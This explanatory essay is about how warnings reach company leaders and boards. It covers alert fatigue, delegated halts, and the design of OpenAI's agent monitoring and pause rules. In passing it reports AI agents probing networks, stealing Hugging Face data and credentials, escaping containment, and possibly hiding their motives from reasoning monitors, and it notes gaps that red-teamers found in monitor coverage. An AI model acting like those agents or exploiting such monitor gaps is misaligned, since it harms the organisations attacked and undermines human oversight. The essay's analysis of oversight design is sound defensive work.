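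The survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG is better evidence of concealment, because most respondents who used AI at work admitted hiding it. To connect the two findings, a researcher would have to question executives and staff at the same companies and check both sets of answers against software records.

The McKinsey figures are two years old, and executives have probably learned more about AI use since. The figures also cover people's use of AI tools rather than what the tools do. An executive could know how many employees used an AI agent and still not know that the agent had opened an account on a supplier's website.

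### Do top managers know only 4% of problems?

Another 4% figure comes from the "iceberg of ignorance", a claim that circulates widely among management consultants. Form Follows Function's *The Ignorance of Management* quotes the usual version, which credits a 1989 study by a consultant called Sidney Yoshida. Front-line employees supposedly know 100% of an organization's front-line problems, supervisors 74%, middle managers 9% and top managers 4%.

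Its origin is unclear. Leading for Change's *Spotting the Iceberg of Ignorance* links the numbers to Yoshida's work for Calsonic, a Japanese maker of car parts, but cautions that they may not be accurate. A Lean Journey refers to a study he presented at an event. None of these accounts explains how Yoshida counted the problems or tested what each manager knew. Even if he did both carefully, one company in the 1980s would be weak evidence about organizations in general.

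Welliver (1992), in *Going to the Gemba*, used an "Iceberg of Knowledge" without percentages to describe how the people who know about a company's problems are at the bottom, while those with power are at the top. He drew on his experience at Boeing for an example. In late 1989 Boeing's managers were confident that their engineers would accept a new contract, but the engineers' union flatly rejected it. Managers then went to talk to the engineers by the thousands.

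The percentages would be hard to interpret even if they were accurate. Many retellings drop the words "front-line", which changes the meaning. A factory's front-line problems include every jammed machine and missing screw, and 4% of them might be more than a chief executive needs to know about. The figure of 100% for employees is also implausible, because nobody notices some problems, as the hospital studies found.

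Taken literally, the numbers would also mean that most of the loss happens between supervisors and middle managers. Supervisors would know of 74% of the problems their staff know of, middle managers would know of only 12% of what supervisors know, and top managers would know of 44% of what middle managers know. A company that believed this should concentrate on the hand-off from supervisors to middle managers. People rarely draw that lesson from the iceberg, and it is best to treat the 4% as a slogan.

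### A study that could measure the loss

There is fairly strong evidence that people pass on bad news less readily than good. Distrust, ambition and a sense of futility seem to make this worse. The evidence on how much information is lost is much weaker. The gap of 56 percentage points in the Lester experiment comes from strangers in a laboratory, and the 60% figure for software projects comes from a model. No one has published a comparable figure for warnings about AI systems.

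An AI company could measure how much information it loses by combining a review of randomly chosen logs and staff reports with the comparison of good and bad news described earlier. Specialists who did not know the outcomes would choose 200 events from the past year that an executive should have heard about, and 200 pieces of good news of similar importance, such as a test result that beat expectations. Outside reviewers would then search tickets, emails and board papers to find how far up the company each item got, how long it took and which details were lost.

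With 200 items of each kind, the study would probably detect a difference of 14 percentage points or more, such as 70% of good news reaching an executive but only 56% of bad news. It would need more items if many came from the same few teams. The study would avoid the bias of accident inquiries because its sample would include warnings that led to nothing. It would also distinguish events nobody noticed from those someone noticed but failed to pass on.

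The audited project teams seem to have changed their behaviour for the researchers, which staff could not have done if the reviewers used old records. But the records would miss conversations in corridors, so the reviewers would have to interview some of the people involved. The company could then test a remedy by choosing half its teams at random and having them attach the original note to every summary for six months.

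METR's team at Anthropic already has access like an employee's, which would cover much of the material. The team would also need the board papers, which most employees never see.

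## Whether leaders can use live information

Managers can lose part of a warning each time they pass it on, so a company might do better to have software alert its leaders directly. Supporters also argue that AI agents act too fast for ordinary reports. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's agents took a few hours to carry out an attack that would have taken a skilled human hacker weeks, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Sceptics reply that leaders would receive far more alerts than they could read and would soon ignore them.

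The software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 gives some support to both sides. When the New York market opened, the software sent more than four million orders when it had only 212 to fill, and Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. While looking for the fault, staff removed code from servers that were working properly, which increased the losses.

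A report to Knight's board would have arrived after the firm had lost the money. An email to the chief executive might have gone unread, as the previous 97 emails had. Knight needed someone with the authority to stop trading before anyone had found the cause.

### OpenAI's rules for alerts and halts

OpenAI has moved towards this approach since August 2026. Its announcement of 18 August described detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. These detectors refer possible problems to more powerful automated reviewers, which examine the model's available reasoning, its actions and the full sequence of events. By late October, the system had four automated layers before a person became involved, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored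 models.

When the system flags something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the responders can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under this rule, on-call staff would have to show that an alert was wrong before letting a suspicious test continue. On 27 June, they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule's effect depends largely on what OpenAI counts as a false alarm. The June alert was correct, since agents were probing the network, but staff explained it by tracing it to a hacking test. If responders can dismiss any alert they can explain, the rule would have changed little that day.

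OpenAI claims that the monitors it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if those monitors had caught only the first theft of Hugging Face's data, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the new rules could have limited the damage. Allowing 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 to investigate, the tests would have been paused by about 05:40. The log in OpenAI's technical report shows that agents had shared stolen credentials by 05:04 but did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07.

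The 35-second halt that OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* can start without a person ordering it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that monitors can either raise an alert or pause a job themselves, depending on the risk. To pause a job, they send its identification number to the central control system, which then rejects the job's next request to run the model. Researchers therefore don't have to build a stop button into each program they write.

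OpenAI's 35-second figure for stopping an AI in development excludes the time needed to decide to stop it. In the containment failure of 20 September, a person began checking three minutes after monitoring flagged the agent, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier. A faster alert would have made little difference, because a person was already checking.

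OpenAI now says that jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is the right kind of remedy, but an earlier automatic shutdown failed in September, so the company needs to test the new one regularly.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the coverage of the monitoring that OpenAI used up to 21 July, before these changes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged a more general limitation, which is that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Monitoring actions as well as reasoning reduces this problem, because a monitor can detect a forbidden connection whatever the agent wrote before opening it.

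### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when serious events are rare. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a week, and something serious happens in ten of them. Its monitor catches 95% of the serious cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless sessions. On average it will flag 9.5 serious cases and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 250 hours a week, or the work of about six full-time employees.

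The company could add a second automated review that examines each flagged session in full. Suppose this review keeps 90% of the genuine alerts and only 2% of the false ones.

| Per million sessions | First monitor alone | With a second review |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases flagged, out of ten | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 0.9% | 30% |
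| Staff time to check them | 252 hours | 7 hours |

The second review discards about one serious case a week. The company might still catch more overall, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a study published in 2005 by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

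If the company's analysts were similarly prone to error, they would miss 30% of the genuine alerts from the first monitor and find about 6.7 serious cases. After the second review, they would find 7.2 serious cases even if they missed 16% of the genuine alerts. Reading an agent's logs is different from searching a picture, so a company would need to measure its own analysts' miss rate before relying on these estimates.

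The second review also has to make different mistakes from the first. If the company builds both on similar models, harmless behaviour that triggers one may well trigger the other. If the second review let through 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, staff would receive about 200 false alerts a week, and only 4% of the alerts they received would be genuine.

Grouping alerts can help, because serious incidents may involve many sessions at once. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. If 700 of the 10,000 sessions in a single hacking test went wrong, a monitor that caught 95% of them, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others because practising hacking looks suspicious, would produce about 1,130 alerts, of which 665 would be genuine. A responder who saw these alerts grouped under the same test could treat them as one incident.

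### Alert fatigue and overload

Hospitals have studied the problem of too many alerts. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded bedside monitor alarms in five intensive care units for 31 days. Staff heard 187 alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers checked, 89% were false.

In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding one is often the right decision. A 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians by Jessica Ancker and colleagues gives better evidence that the number of alerts itself affects how clinicians respond. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. However, clinicians with more complicated patients also receive more reminders,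 which could explain some of the drop.

Computer security teams have the same problem. When Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security analysts for a 2022 paper, the analysts said most of their alarms had legitimate explanations, such as a colleague's authorized work. OpenAI's responders seem to have thought the June alert also had a legitimate explanation.

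An ignored alert can be very expensive. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card numbers. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a monitoring team in Bangalore alerted headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Target had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically, and the thieves took 40 million card numbers.

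Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that before the Hugging Face attack the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data so quickly that employees struggled to monitor every system in real time. OpenAI disputes parts of this account, which appears in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's monitors did not cover these tests, so staff had too few useful alerts and more raw data than anyone could read. Their experience supports automated monitoring, but it doesn't show that they would have had time to respond to its alerts.

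Directors are overloaded too, though mostly by long documents. In 2019 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission reviewed seven large financial companies and found that important information about risks such as misconduct was often buried in long, dense board papers. Figures on length come mainly from companies that sell help with board papers. One of them, Board Intelligence, has put the average set at more than 200 pages. Reading 200 pages at two minutes each would take almost seven hours.

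Courts may not accept too much complex information as an excuse. In 2011 an Australian judge, John Middleton, ruled that directors of the shopping-centre company Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that misclassified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt. The directors had pointed to the volume and complexity of their papers, but Middleton replied that a board "can control the information it receives".

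Herbert Simon, an economist who studied decision-making, argued in 1971 that an information system saves people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A boardroom screen showing every alert would fail this test, while a system that examined a million sessions and sent the directors two notices a month would pass if it chose the right ones.

Sorting alerts by severity can also make people take them more seriously. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two teaching hospitals that used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. Doctors accepted 10% of warnings at the hospital that displayed them all the same way, and 29% at the one that sorted them into three levels. For the most dangerous combinations, doctors accepted 34% at the first hospital and 100% at the second, because the second hospital's software did not let them prescribe those combinations.

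### Decisions to delegate in advance

Automatic blocks can cause harm. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomized trial of software that made it very hard to prescribe a common antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner. With the block, clinicians responded as intended to 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

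A company should therefore delegate a decision in advance when acting is cheap and easy to reverse but waiting could be costly. Suppose pausing a test costs $20,000, and a serious case that nobody stops costs $1 million on average. If a pause prevents all of that harm, it is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 2% chance of being genuine. In the earlier example, an alert from the first monitor has only a 0.9% chance, so the software should send it for a second review. If the second review also flags it, the chance is 30%, so the software could pause that session immediately and let a person decide whether to resume it.

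The table gives one way for an AI company to divide such decisions.

| Decision | Who can make it alone | Who hears about it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a test or training run | Software or the on-call responder | The responsible executive, within an hour |
| Cut off an agent's credentials or network access | The on-call responder | The responsible executive, within an hour |
| Warn an outside organization that agents are attacking it | The head of security | The chief executive at once; directors the same day |
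| Restart after an unexplained security breach | An executive who does not run the project | Directors, before the restart |
| Keep running a system despite a serious known risk | The chief executive, unless the board objects | Directors, before the decision takes effect |

Restarting requires more authority than stopping because an unwise restart can let the same agents try again, while an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time.

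Responders may still hesitate to stop an expensive training run at three in the morning. Executives can make the decision easier by promising beforehand that nobody will be penalized for pausing in good faith, and by keeping that promise the first time a pause proves unnecessary.

The table suits research, where a pause mostly inconveniences the company. If a hospital relies on an AI assistant to schedule operations, suddenly halting the assistant might do more harm than the fault itself. The supplier could instead stop the assistant from changing bookings while still letting staff read the schedule.

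Directors also need a higher reporting threshold than executives. In the earlier example, the system correctly flags eight or nine serious cases a week, or about 450 a year, which would overwhelm a board even without false alarms. Directors could receive immediate notice only when agents cross a critical security boundary or when staff still can't explain an event after a day. A monthly count of the other cases would help them notice trends.

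### Testing where to set the thresholds

OpenAI has taken a first step towards testing its thresholds. Its July post on long-running models describes using new safeguards in replays of a small set of internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about the software, but only for failures OpenAI already knew about. The replays don't test how responders behave after weeks of false alarms.

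To test the people as well, a company could hide simulated incidents among its real alerts, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The company would randomly assign each week a low, medium or high alert threshold, then compare how many simulated incidents responders stopped within 30 minutes, how many harmless sessions they paused and how many hours they spent. It should assign whole weeks because fatigue depends on the total number of alerts a person receives.

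The experiment would need about 200 simulated incidents at each threshold to reliably distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one, and more if the same few people handled most of them. At 12 a week, 600 incidents would take almost a year. A faster pace could spoil the results, because responders who see many serious cases will probably become better at spotting them. As in the warfarin trial, someone independent should be able to stop the experiment if it causes harm.

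The board would still have to choose a threshold after seeing the results. Suppose the company made its first monitor more sensitive, so that it caught 99% of serious cases but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions. With the same second review as before, staff would receive 180 more false alerts a week and, on average, about a third of an extra serious case. They would spend 125 hours checking 500 false alerts for each additional serious case. If a serious case costs $1 million, the extra checking is worthwhile unless the added alerts make staff miss cases they would otherwise have caught. The trial would measure that effect, and the board could then decide how many unnecessary pauses it would accept to prevent one more serious case.

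A single board has too few members for an experiment, but researchers could recruit several hundred directors from different companies. Each director would read either a 50-page or a 250-page set of board papers for a fictional AI company, then say what they would ask management. Both sets would contain the same warning about an agent, and half of each group would also receive the warning as a separate one-page notice. If directors with the long papers and the notice did as well as those with the short papers, companies could focus on sending urgent notices before trying to shorten everything else.
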